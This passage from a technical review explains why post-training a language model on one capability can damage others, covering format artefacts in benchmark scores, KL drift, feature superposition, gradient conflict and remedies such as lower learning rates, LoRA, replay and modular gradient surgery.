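| Reasoning, after instruction tuning, much mixed data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning, after instruction tuning, much code data | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7% | 6.7% |

In the first row, the gains cancel most of the losses, so the average score would show little change. Harmon and colleagues describe losses below 10% as low and those from 10% to 20% as moderate. By that standard, most common kinds of post-training do limited damage, and narrow training does more. Larger models usually lost somewhat less.

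The losses varied by subject. Llama lost 25.3% of the culture items during instruction tuning but only 5.9% of the science and technology items. But the culture group contains just two tasks, recommending films and judging statements about sport, so its result is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL, unlike Huan and colleagues, who found one in their experiment with mathematics. But Harmon's group compared released models, which gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

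Some of the losses in the table may reflect the format of the models' answers more than a loss of knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues asked plain questions of the models with extra pre-training on code, the models often put their answers inside a program, which made them appear to have lost a great deal of knowledge. Much of this apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included a few examples of the expected format. Some models trained on code reasoning answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the letter of an option. Using another language model to find the answers reduced the most extreme losses but left the overall trends unchanged.

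### A gain and a loss that depend on the form of the answer

Answer format can exaggerate gains as well as losses. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 30 billion weights that works in English and eight Indian languages. They used RL to train two versions from the same SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). They trained the version they released on mathematics, structured output, multiple-choice questions and office tasks that used software tools, with rewards that didn't depend on the language of the reply.

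The score on MATH rose by 36.07 points. The F1 score on XQuAD-Indic, where the model answers questions about a passage in an Indian language, fell by 19.32 points. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. The score on the English version of the test rose by 11.71 points.

The MATH grader looks for a final answer inside a box, which the model draws with a formatting command. The model boxed 55.2% of its answers before RL and 91.6% afterwards. The boxed answers were correct 91.1% of the time before and 92.6% after. Pooling all 5,000 problems gives a slightly different gain of 34.80 points, which divides as follows:

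- more boxed answers: (91.6 − 55.2) × 0.911 = 33.1 points
- more accurate boxed answers: 1.4 points
- credit for unboxed answers: 0.3 points

About 95% of the gain therefore came with the increase in boxed answers. This doesn't prove that the model could already solve the problems, because it may have left out the box when it had no good answer, and Raj and colleagues didn't regrade the unboxed replies. But most of the MATH gain was probably a change of format. The starting model already scored 72.92% on AIME 2025, a harder competition, so it would be odd if it could solve only half of MATH, and its AIME score rose by just 1.46 points.

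The loss on XQuAD-Indic is harder to interpret. Grading that allowed for longer replies changed F1 by at most 0.24 points, so wordiness wasn't the cause. The cause could instead be the language of the answers. Raj and colleagues report that the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and a correct answer in English scores almost nothing when the reference is in Hindi. The model may still have been finding the right words in the passage and then translating them.

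However, a separate scoring of the same model, with almost the same F1, lists 80% of the answers as mostly in Indian script. If that figure is right, most answers were in the right language but incorrect. Translating the answers and grading them again would show whether the model had lost an ability or switched its default language.

RL may have favoured English without anyone intending it, since a model can earn reward for a tool command or data field written in English. Answers in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average than answers to the same prompt in Indian script. But the two groups may have differed in other ways too, and the gap was only 0.066 when Raj and colleagues included very short answers.

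### The sibling model and its later recovery

The second version, which Raj and colleagues call a sibling, was also trained to follow instructions in Indian languages. Training gave it extra reward for using the right script and reduced its reward for repeating itself. About 10% of its prompts were in English, to stop it from answering English questions in Indian script, as an earlier attempt had done.

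| Test | Starting model | Released model | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | 86.76 |
| XQuAD-Indic (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | 50.44 |
| IFEval-Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 | 72.29 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.92 | 74.38 | 65.42 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.35 | 61.27 | 48.21 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.67 | 77.26 | 63.34 |

The sibling recovered the lost scores in Indian languages and kept the gain on MATH, but it did worse than the released model at programming, competition mathematics and general knowledge. The size of the loss depends on the baseline. On LiveCodeBench, the sibling scores 13 points below the released model but only 3 below the starting model, so most of the gap comes from the released model's improvement over the starting model. The average over 33 metrics hides these differences, because the sibling and the released model both score 66.12%.

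The extra reward didn't ensure that replies used the right script either. On one set of translated instructions, the share of replies in the right script fell from 95.1% before RL to 84.6%, even though the sibling completed more tasks. Raj and colleagues changed the data, rewards and several training settings together, so they can't say which change produced the recovery.

A test of software tool use gives a clearer example of a changed default. The sibling's scores fell close to zero on items that require several commands in one message, because it usually sent one command and stopped. When given another turn, it supplied the missing command in 95 of the 96 cases examined. It could still produce the commands but had learned to send them one at a time, as in its training.

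Raj and colleagues then trained the sibling model for 20 steps with rewards from another language model that compared its answers. The sibling's F1 score on XQuAD-Indic fell from 50.44 to 17.67, while its score for following instructions about a supplied Indian-language text rose by about 4 points. Longer answers may account for some of the fall, since extra words lower F1.

Next they used distillation, training the collapsed model to match the earlier sibling's word probabilities, without any reward. After 20 steps it scored 47.13, regaining about 90% of what it had lost. The quick recovery is consistent with the ability having survived but doesn't prove it, because the sibling's probabilities carry a lot of information about how to do the task, and the collapse had also taken only 20 steps.

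Raj and colleagues used one training run per version and give no margins of error for the test scores. Chance is unlikely to explain a 19-point fall on a test of any reasonable size, but the released model's 2.12-point fall on IFEval-Hindi is much less certain to be a real loss.

A measured loss can result from using the wrong starting checkpoint. In one comparison, this mistake made scores for summarising text appear to fall by 10.87 points, when they had risen by 5.81. It also made the gain on AIME 2025 appear to be 40 points instead of 1.46. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched, so the mistake was found only from the recorded location of the model file.

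### Testing too early

Even a correct measurement can mislead if it is taken too early in training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the model that Huan and colleagues used, on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning written by a larger model. They made eight passes through the data (640 steps) and tested checkpoints along the way. The table gives averages over three training runs.

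| Measure | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
| Length of IFEval replies (tokens) | 3,700 | 28,300 | 8,900 | 3,800 |

Training on mathematics lowered the instruction-following score by 6 points after the first pass but had raised it by 4 points after eight, so someone who tested only after the first pass would report a loss.

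Reply length helps to explain the dip. At step 20, the average reply to an IFEval prompt was close to the limit of 32,768 tokens, so many replies probably ran out of space before reaching an answer. The model had learned to write long reasoning before it learned to use it. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but kept the same approach until it ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error, found it by solving the problem another way, and corrected it.

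After a single training pass with a smaller learning rate, Ren and colleagues got 40.5 on IFEval, close to the 42.3 of the earlier SFT model with long reasoning. Part of the damage that Huan and colleagues found may therefore have been temporary.

Recovery isn't guaranteed, though. The same model, trained on short human-written solutions of mixed quality, finished at 52.8 on IFEval and 20.4 on LiveCodeBench, well below where it started. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse on every test. Granite-4.1-8B finished 13 points down on IFEval, although it improved on the other eight tests. The three models tested for safety complied with harmful requests more often after training on long reasoning. Training can also go on too long. After 16 passes at twice the learning rate, with the rate not reduced over time, scores fell again, including in mathematics.

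An early dip still matters to anyone who uses that checkpoint. It just isn't a good estimate of what the finished training will cost.

### How to check a loss

A developer who sees a score fall can work through the possible causes in this order:

1. Confirm that the "before" model is the exact checkpoint from which training started. Give both models the same questions, length limit and grader.
2. Run the old model twice to see how many answers change without training. Then calculate the standard error of the net fall from the items lost and gained, and allow for the number of tests. If the fall is within the noise, test more items before concluding anything, because a small test can also miss real damage.
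3. Read a sample of the newly failed answers and grade them for meaning, ignoring boxes, letters, language and length. Count the replies that hit the length limit separately. If the score recovers under this grading, the format changed.
4. Ask explicitly for the old behaviour. Name the language, show examples of the format or allow another turn. If the model then succeeds, its default changed, a distinction that CapTrack builds into its tests.
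5. If training is still under way, repeat the test at several later checkpoints.
6. Treat a fall that survives all of these checks as probable loss of ability. To find out how deep it goes, retrain a copy briefly on a few examples of the lost task and test it on different ones. Give the same examples to a model that never had the ability. If the first copy learns much faster, training had probably suppressed the ability without erasing it.

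## Why does training one capability damage another?

If a capability still appears to have worsened after all of these checks, the cause must be how training changed the weights. A short calculation shows how a single training step for one task affects performance on another. It is harder to explain why the effect can be harmful, and researchers have looked for explanations in how networks store knowledge and in how much training changes a model's answers.

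### A single training step

The loss on a task measures how wrong the model's answers are. For each weight, the training program calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its loss on task A is (3, 1), and the gradient of its loss on task B is (−1, 2). A step of size s on task A subtracts s times A's gradient from the weights. To first order, the losses change by

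change in A's loss ≈ −s × (gradient of A · gradient of A)

change in B's loss ≈ −s × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With s = 0.1, A's loss falls by 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1.0. The dot product of the two gradients is −3 + 2 = −1, so B's loss rises by 0.1. If the dot product had been positive, training on A would have helped B.

The program can avoid the harm by removing the part of A's gradient that conflicts with B's:

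(3, 1) − (−1/5) × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4)

Here −1 is the dot product of the two gradients and 5 is the squared length of B's. The new direction has a dot product of zero with B's gradient, so B's loss doesn't change to first order. A's loss still falls by 0.1 × (2.8 × 3 + 1.4 × 1) = 0.98. In general, this projection keeps a fraction 1 − c² of A's gain, where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In the example c is −0.14, so the projection removes only 2% of the gain. At −0.7 it would remove about half, and if the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, it would remove all of it. Several training methods use this projection.

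### What the first-order rule leaves out

The rule leaves out curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. If B's loss has a curvature of 4 in every direction, the original step raises the loss by a further ½ × 4 × 0.1² × 10 = 0.2, twice the first-order effect. The projected step raises the loss by 0.196, although the rule implies no change.

Curvature matters most for forgetting. A model that has already learned B well is near the lowest point of B's loss, where B's gradient is close to zero. The rule therefore predicts almost no harm, and there is no conflicting gradient to project away. The damage comes from the curvature of B's loss and grows with the square of the distance the weights move.

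The rule also assumes that the program steps straight down the gradient. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its first step moves both weights by the same amount. In the example, that step would lower B's loss by 0.1 instead of raising it.

If the steps were small enough, recalculating both gradients at each one and adding up the resulting changes would give the final change in B's loss, whatever the cause. The rule therefore tracks the change in loss but doesn't explain why the gradients conflict.

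*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang et al., 2026) found that the gradients for mathematics and general chat often conflicted when Llama-3.1-8B was trained by RL on both together. That alone is weak evidence that training on one damages the other, because in a model with billions of weights, two unrelated gradients are almost at right angles and will have a slightly negative dot product about half the time.

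The experiments that trained on one subject after the other are more informative. RL on mathematics after RL on chat sharply lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's chat score, while the reverse order did less damage to its mathematics score. The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so a gradient conflict at one setting of the weights can't explain this difference.

Cai and colleagues point to entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are. It usually fell during maths training and rose during chat training. A model trained on maths first had less variety to learn from when chat training began, and its final chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat. When the order was reversed, the final maths score was just 1.3 points below that of a model trained only on maths. Some of this asymmetry may come from the tests, because a point of chat score isn't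 equivalent to a point of maths score.

### More features than dimensions

One possible source of conflict is how networks store information. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers think that each property the model has learned to detect, such as "this text mentions money", corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. They call these properties features.

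A list of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but language models seem to use many more features than that. They can fit the extra features by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a great many features can coexist with little overlap.

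The overlap still has a cost. When the model reads off the strength of feature i, it gets

reading = aᵢ + sum over other features j of aⱼ × (fᵢ · fⱼ)

where a is the strength of a feature and f its direction. The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small because most features are absent most of the time. If two unrelated features each occur in 1% of positions in a text, they occur together in only 0.01%.

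Training on one task can disturb another through superposition, in which features have overlapping directions. If training rotates or strengthens one feature's direction, it also changes the readings of features that overlap with it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes features as competing for limited capacity, and *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) suggests that overlap may increase interference between tasks.

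### A theory of merged features

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, developed this idea into a theory of why SFT damages general capabilities. The theory makes these main assumptions:

- A model's activations are sums of feature directions, and there are many more features than dimensions.
- Training arranges the features as if its goal were to reconstruct them accurately, as in the small networks that Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022.
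- Features rarely occur together in pre-training data, but a group of them nearly always occurs together in narrow fine-tuning data.
- General tests resemble the pre-training data.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one feature for money and another for arithmetic, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two usually occur separately in pre-training, so keeping them distinct is useful. A developer then fine-tunes the model on word problems about prices, where the two always occur together.

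Any overlap between the two features now causes interference on every example. The model can remove it by keeping the two directions at right angles or by merging them into one direction halfway between. Merging loses nothing on the word problems, because the two features always occur together there. It also frees a direction, which reduces interference with all the other features. Chen and colleagues argue that a network short of capacity will therefore merge them.

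Now suppose the model processes a novel in which a character inherits a fortune. The text involves money but no arithmetic, so the money and arithmetic activations should be (1, 0). The merged feature reconstructs them as (0.5, 0.5), so the model wrongly detects arithmetic.

This error can change which word the model predicts next. Suppose the score of the correct word, "fortune", equals the strength of the money feature, and the score of "equals" is 0.2 times money plus 0.9 times arithmetic. Before fine-tuning, "fortune" scores 1 and "equals" scores 0.2. Afterwards, "fortune" scores 0.5 and "equals" scores 0.55, so the model predicts "equals". In the theory's geometric terms, each word has a region of activation space where it scores highest, and the error has moved the activations from the region for "fortune" into the region for "equals".

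### How well the theory is supported

It is uncertain whether a theory inspired by small networks applies to SFT. Those networks learn to reproduce their inputs, whereas a language model learns to predict words. They also learn from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from existing features and may end before any of them merge, even if merging would eventually lower the loss.

Chen and colleagues connect features to weights by giving each feature its own "virtual" row of weights. They prove that such rows exist for any layer, once a linear formula has replaced it. But they use the features themselves to construct the rows that read the activations, so those rows don't depend on the layer's real weights. This makes it true by construction that two such rows are at right angles only when their features are. The result doesn't show how changing the real weights would affect the features.

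They tested the theory mainly through a new training loss, AEGIS, which penalises movement towards the boundaries with competing words. Across three models and 14 fine-tuning tasks, AEGIS usually gave a higher average score on 44 general benchmarks than the methods they compared it with. They also counted crossings, cases where a competing word outscores the correct one on general text. The table gives these counts in millions for Qwen2.5-7B after training on RTE (deciding whether one text implies another), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CodeAlpaca (programming).

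| Crossings (millions) | RTE | GSM8K | CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.57 | 18.57 | 18.57 |
| New after ordinary SFT | 5.70 | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| Repaired by ordinary SFT | 8.66 | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Reported total after ordinary SFT | 16.67 | 4.37 | 5.92 |
| Before + new − repaired | 15.61 | 15.14 | 15.99 |
| New after SFT with AEGIS | 4.31 | 1.55 | 1.37 |

AEGIS reduced new crossings by 24% to 33% compared with ordinary SFT. This shows that the penalty achieves its purpose, but not that merged features caused the crossings. The experiment didn't measure whether any features had merged, and any other cause of drifting activations would produce crossings too.

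The reported totals should also equal the second-to-last row, but they are far off for GSM8K and CodeAlpaca, so at least some of the figures must cover different sets of cases. Ordinary SFT repaired more crossings than it created on all three tasks, which is unexpected under a theory of damage. This is probably because "ordinary SFT" here already included general data as well as the target task. The table has no row for a model trained only on narrow data, which is the case the theory describes.

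Earlier experiments also test the theory. According to the theory, narrow data causes the damage, but Thede and colleagues found that replacing their legal mixture with general instruction data gave no consistent protection. The contrast wasn't large, though, because the legal mixture already contained some general data. RL on mathematics is harder for the theory to explain. Huan and colleagues trained the RL and SFT copies of their model on the same narrow set of problems, yet only the SFT copies suffered broad losses. The features in the problems occurred together equally often for both, so the theory can't explain the difference without another factor, such as the source of the answers.

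### How far the answers move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers from those of the starting model. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on prompts from the new task:

drift = average over prompts of [ sum over answers of p₀ × log(p₀ / p) ]

Here p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer, and p is its probability after training.

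Their simplest experiment uses handwritten digits. The network has to show whether a digit is even or odd, and for an even digit it may answer with any even number, so many ways of answering are equally correct. The next table gives invented probabilities for one picture of an even digit.

| Answer | Starting model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 74.25% | 1% |
| 4 | 20% | 24.75% | 98% |
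| 7 | 20% | 1% | 1% |

X and Y both give an even answer 99% of the time, but X's drift is 0.43 and Y's is 2.74.

RL tends to produce a model like X. The starting model answers "2" three times as often as "4" and earns a reward for both, so training makes both answers more likely and roughly keeps their ratio. SFT produces Y if whoever wrote the labels happened to choose "4" for every even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's tendency to find solutions near the starting model "RL's Razor". They prove that a standard form of RL converges to the closest solution, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. Their proof also measures drift with p and p₀ exchanged.

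### The experiments behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Because a lower learning rate can reduce both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between the two that RL and SFT each reached. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing accuracy on them. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

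In the digit experiment, a small network first learned to recognise digits and pictures of clothing, then trained only on digits. Each method had about 500 runs. For each measure of change, the table shows how well a fitted curve accounted for the loss of accuracy on clothing.

| What changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Answers on the new task (drift) | 0.96 |
| The same, with p and p₀ exchanged | 0.93 |
| Answers on the new task, by total variation | 0.80 |
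| Activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights | 0.34–0.58 |

RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, so knowing the method added little once the drift was known.

Three further experiments went beyond correlation by changing the training answers directly. When SFT used the correct labels closest to the starting model's own answers, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. When SFT used answers from an RL-trained network, it matched RL. In a chemistry experiment with four methods, the two that learned from the model's own answers forgot less than the two that used outside answers, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers. These results suggest that the answers a model learns from matter more than the choice between RL and SFT.

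Drift also helps explain results from other studies. DPO limits how far a model drifts, which could be why it did less damage than SFT in Thede and colleagues' experiments, and why steerability worsened when Dierking and colleagues loosened that limit.

### Why drift might predict forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why drift on a new task should damage old ones. The curvature calculation suggests part of the answer. Near the lowest point of an old task's loss, damage to that task grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. For small changes, so does drift on the new task. The two therefore tend to rise together if the directions of weight change that matter for the new task also matter for the old one.

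Their step-by-step measurements on the digit network agree with this. Steps that caused more drift on digits also tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on clothing.

The feature theory gives a stricter link between drift and changes in a model's output. Chen and colleagues show that a model's preferred next word can't change as long as drift stays below a limit. The limit is higher when the word has a larger lead over its competitors. The proof relies on an approximation for small changes. It also concerns drift on the text where the model is predicting that word, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift on the new task. A model trained on chemistry could drift little on chemistry questions and still drift a lot on history questions.

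### The limits of drift as a predictor

The relation was weaker in language models: the curve's R² was 0.71 for Qwen, compared with 0.96 for the small digit network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation in Qwen to noise in their measurements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) overstates the finding when it calls forgetting directly proportional to drift and cites the figure of 0.96. That figure comes from the digit network, and the fit is a curve, not a straight line through zero.

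*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets. Squaring it gives 0.27, so a straight line would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Larger drift didn't always mean more forgetting. Some of the gap from 0.71 may come from pooling different models and datasets, which can blur a relation that holds within each one, and from estimating drift on just 100 examples. But if the relation differs for each model and dataset, a developer can't use drift to predict forgetting without measuring some forgetting first.

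Training length is a more serious problem for the idea that drift determines how much instruction following a model loses. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, instruction following dropped early in SFT on mathematics and later recovered. If drift on mathematics kept growing throughout, it can't have determined the loss of instruction following. They didn't report drift, so it may have peaked early, but after eight passes through the data, learning to imitate another model's reasoning, the model had probably not returned to its original answers.

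The quality of the training answers and the starting model also mattered. Ren and colleagues' model did not recover when it learned from short solutions of mixed quality, and in Thede and colleagues' experiments the same legal data harmed Llama far more than Qwen. Both effects are as large as many of the differences between RL and SFT. Drift could still explain them, since poor answers might cause more drift and Llama might have drifted further than Qwen, but nobody seems to have checked. If drift was similar in these cases, answer quality and starting model must affect forgetting in some other way.

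Developers also can't use a single measure of drift to predict which capability will worsen. Thede and colleagues found that losses in different capabilities were only weakly related, so drift can at best predict the average loss.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Conflicting gradients, merged features and drift could all occur in the same model. Merging might be the reason gradients conflict, and drift might measure how much merging has happened. The following experiments would show whether one of them can explain the damage without the others.

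The simplest test is to repeat the run by Ren and colleagues and measure drift at every checkpoint. If instruction following recovers while drift on mathematics stays high, drift isn't enough to cause the loss in instruction following.

Another test is to train two copies of a model, one on narrow data and one on varied data, until they have the same drift and the same score on the new task. If only drift matters, the two copies should forget equally on average. The feature theory predicts more damage from the narrow data.

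Researchers could test that theory directly by estimating the feature directions before and after training and checking whether features that occurred together had moved closer. The theory also predicts that the model in the invented example will get worse at texts about money without arithmetic, but not at texts that contain both. If capabilities fall without any merging, or fall equally everywhere, the theory is wrong or incomplete.

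It would also help to know which part of the network changed. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* describes conflicting earlier findings. Some studies found that forgetting came mostly from the classifier, the final part that turns features into answers, while more recent ones found that the features themselves change in ways that are hard to detect. A researcher can test this by freezing the features and retraining only the final layer on the old task. If performance fully recovers, the information survived, which counts against merging because merged features can't be separated again at the output.

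### What each explanation predicts for larger models

Larger models have more weights and more dimensions, so unrelated gradients and unrelated features should overlap less by chance. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions reduces the typical overlap of two random directions from 0.016 to 0.011. But a larger model probably also learns more features, so the feature theory predicts less damage only if dimensions grow faster than features, and nobody knows whether they do.

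For RL, the drift account predicts more clearly that a more capable model should forget less, because it has to move less to master the same task. If the starting model answers correctly with probability q, the closest solution that is always correct has a drift of −log q, in the version with p and p₀ exchanged. This is 2.3 when q is 10%, but only 0.05 when q is 95%. SFT on outside answers may not have this advantage, because the model has to move towards those answers however often its own are correct. In practice, developers give better models harder tasks, which could cancel the advantage.

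The evidence fits the part of the prediction about SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment with SFT on models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general scores, but as they learned the new task, their scores fell in much the same way as the smaller models' did. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't repeat the RL runs at the larger sizes, so the more interesting part of the prediction, about RL, remains untested. Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion weights but don't report how much the two largest forgot.

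## Can the damage be avoided, and at what price?

Many remedies reduce the harm that training for one capability does to others, but some work only by making the model learn less. Plotting each setting of a training method as a point on a graph helps to tell these remedies apart. The horizontal axis shows the model's gain on the new task, and the vertical axis shows its average score on older tasks. Some settings are poor choices because another setting does better on both axes. The remaining points form the method's frontier, along which a larger gain always comes with a lower score on the older tasks.

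A remedy can reduce the damage by giving up some of the gain, which moves the model along the same trade-off frontier. It can also move the frontier outwards, so the model keeps more of its other capabilities for the same gain. A new method can seem to move the frontier when researchers compare it with a poorly tuned version of the old one.

### Smaller steps

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate prevented much of the decline in general capabilities from SFT on specialised data, while the model did about as well in its target domain. Where some decline remained, they reduced it further by giving some tokens more weight than others in the training loss, but no method they tried removed the trade-off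 completely.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT to choose software tools. They compared the setting that maximised the tool-use score with one that had a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on a set of older capabilities. The tool-use test has only 97 items, so the 1.03-point drop amounts to one item, averaged over three runs, and the gentler setting may not have made the model worse at tool use at all.

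A learning rate slightly below the one that gives the highest new-task score should usually reduce the damage to older tasks while barely lowering that score. Near its peak, the new-task score changes little with the learning rate, but the damage to older tasks usually still increases with it. A developer who looks only at the new task will therefore tend to set the rate too high.

Joshi and colleagues show that some of SFT's bad reputation comes from poor tuning, which matters for the dispute about whose answers a model should learn from. In the case where *Retaining by Doing* had found the most forgetting from SFT, they found an SFT setting that matched RL on the new task and left older capabilities essentially intact. They also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a model writes its own answer and learns from a copy of itself that has been given a reference answer. When they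 tuned both methods for gain and retention, SFT did about as well as self-distillation. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it too could cause a lot of forgetting when they tuned it only for the new task. Most of their comparisons are with self-distillation, so they don't overturn the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared RL and SFT over dozens of settings.

To avoid the damage, the developer has to train several versions and test each on older capabilities as well as the new one. Joshi and colleagues pick the version with the highest sum of the new-task gain and the average change across nine older categories. Because the rule uses an average, a 9-point loss in a single category lowers the sum by only 1 point. They also suggest saving effort by testing on a small subset of older capabilities. This risks missing losses in the untested ones, since Thede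 and colleagues found that most losses barely predict one another.

Gentle training isn't always safe either. After one pass through the data at a low learning rate, a model may still be in the early dip that Ren and colleagues found, and longer training would have reversed it.

### Keeping the weights close to the original

Developers can also limit how far the weights end up from where they started. One way is to merge the trained model with the original:

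merged weights = original weights + c × (trained weights − original weights)

Setting c to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Another way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a restricted correction to each table of weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 table holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA makes the correction by multiplying a 4,096 × 16 table by a 16 × 4,096 table. These two smaller tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, 0.8% as many as the full table.

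Thede and colleagues tried both methods when they used SFT to train their medium-sized models on legal data. Giving the trained weights a larger share, or raising LoRA's rank, improved legal performance but increased forgetting, and doing the opposite reduced both. They conclude that limiting all changes equally can't reduce forgetting without also reducing learning.

The trade can still be worth making. SFT had improved the models' LegalBench scores far less than it had lowered their other capabilities, so many developers would gladly give up some of the gain to avoid some of the loss.

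Thede and colleagues had more success repairing the damage afterwards. A further round of DPO brought Llama's instruction following back to within 1.7% of the original model's, and raised the share of relevant information in its replies to 4.8% above the original. Both had fallen by more than 13% after SFT. Llama's ability to keep track of a conversation recovered only partly. The repair used 126,000 preference examples, about twice as many as the 60,000 examples in the SFT data.

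### Replaying old material

Replay means mixing examples of older tasks into the new training, as in BELUGA's mixtures, which included ordinary data. The examples have to suit the capabilities at risk, which may be why general instruction data didn't reliably protect Thede and colleagues' models.

A developer who replays several kinds of material must also decide how much weight to give each. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose RECAP, which adjusts these weights during RL. They had found that open reasoning models got worse at perceiving what is in a picture and staying faithful to their sources. The usual safeguard is a penalty on drift from the original model, but it is calculated on the new task's prompts, so it can miss drift on other prompts.

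*Beyond Reasoning Gains* sets out the procedure as a loop, in which every objective begins with the same weight:

1. Draw a small batch from the reasoning tasks and from the replayed material.
2. Calculate the loss separately for each objective.
3. Compare it with that objective's recent losses, to see whether it has levelled off or is fluctuating.
4. Give less weight to objectives that have levelled off and more to those that lag or fluctuate, then update the model.

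Phan and colleagues tested RECAP on two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and report that it preserved general capabilities and improved reasoning. It needs no additional model, but the developer has to collect replay data and devote part of the training to it. It also can't adjust for the loss of a capability that the replay data doesn't cover, because it doesn't measure that loss.

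### Several subjects in one RL run

Cai and colleagues studied what goes wrong when RL is used to teach a model several subjects. If the subjects are taught in sequence, the model may forget the first one. Training on the first may also limit how much the model learns from the second, which they call rigidity. For example, the model learned chat less well after maths. Adding instruction following as a third stage lowered the maths and chat scores further.

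If the developer mixes the subjects in every batch instead, the gradients from different subjects often conflict. Changing the proportions didn't solve this. A model trained on 90% maths and 10% chat still did worse at maths than one trained on maths alone.

Their remedy, modular gradient surgery, applies the projection explained in the previous section separately to each module, such as one layer's attention weights. Suppose two subjects' gradients have a dot product of −2 in one module and +3 in another. The total is +1, so a projection based on the whole gradient would leave the conflict in the first module uncorrected. If the dot products are −3 and +2, the total is −1, and the projection would alter both modules although only one has a conflict. In both cases, projecting each module separately alters only the module with the conflict.

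The table compares three ways of training on maths and chat together. The last column gives the average score on eleven tests, including tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Method | Maths | Chat | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simple mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Surgery on the whole gradient | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Surgery by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
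| Qwen-2.5-7B | Simple mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Surgery on the whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Surgery by module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Gradient surgery by module raised the overall average by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, with very little training overhead. But the older method, surgery on the whole gradient, came within 0.1 and 0.7 points of those results, and these differences could easily be noise. The evidence for treating modules separately is stronger with three subjects, where Llama averaged 32.6 with surgery by module, 30.3 with surgery on the whole gradient and 27.3 with simple mixing.

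The gain is also uneven. About two thirds of Qwen's average improvement came from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Surgery protects only the subjects in the batch. On three tests of general knowledge and logic, Llama's average rose from 23.7 to 29.3, while Qwen's fell from 36.5 to 35.3.

### One specialist per subject

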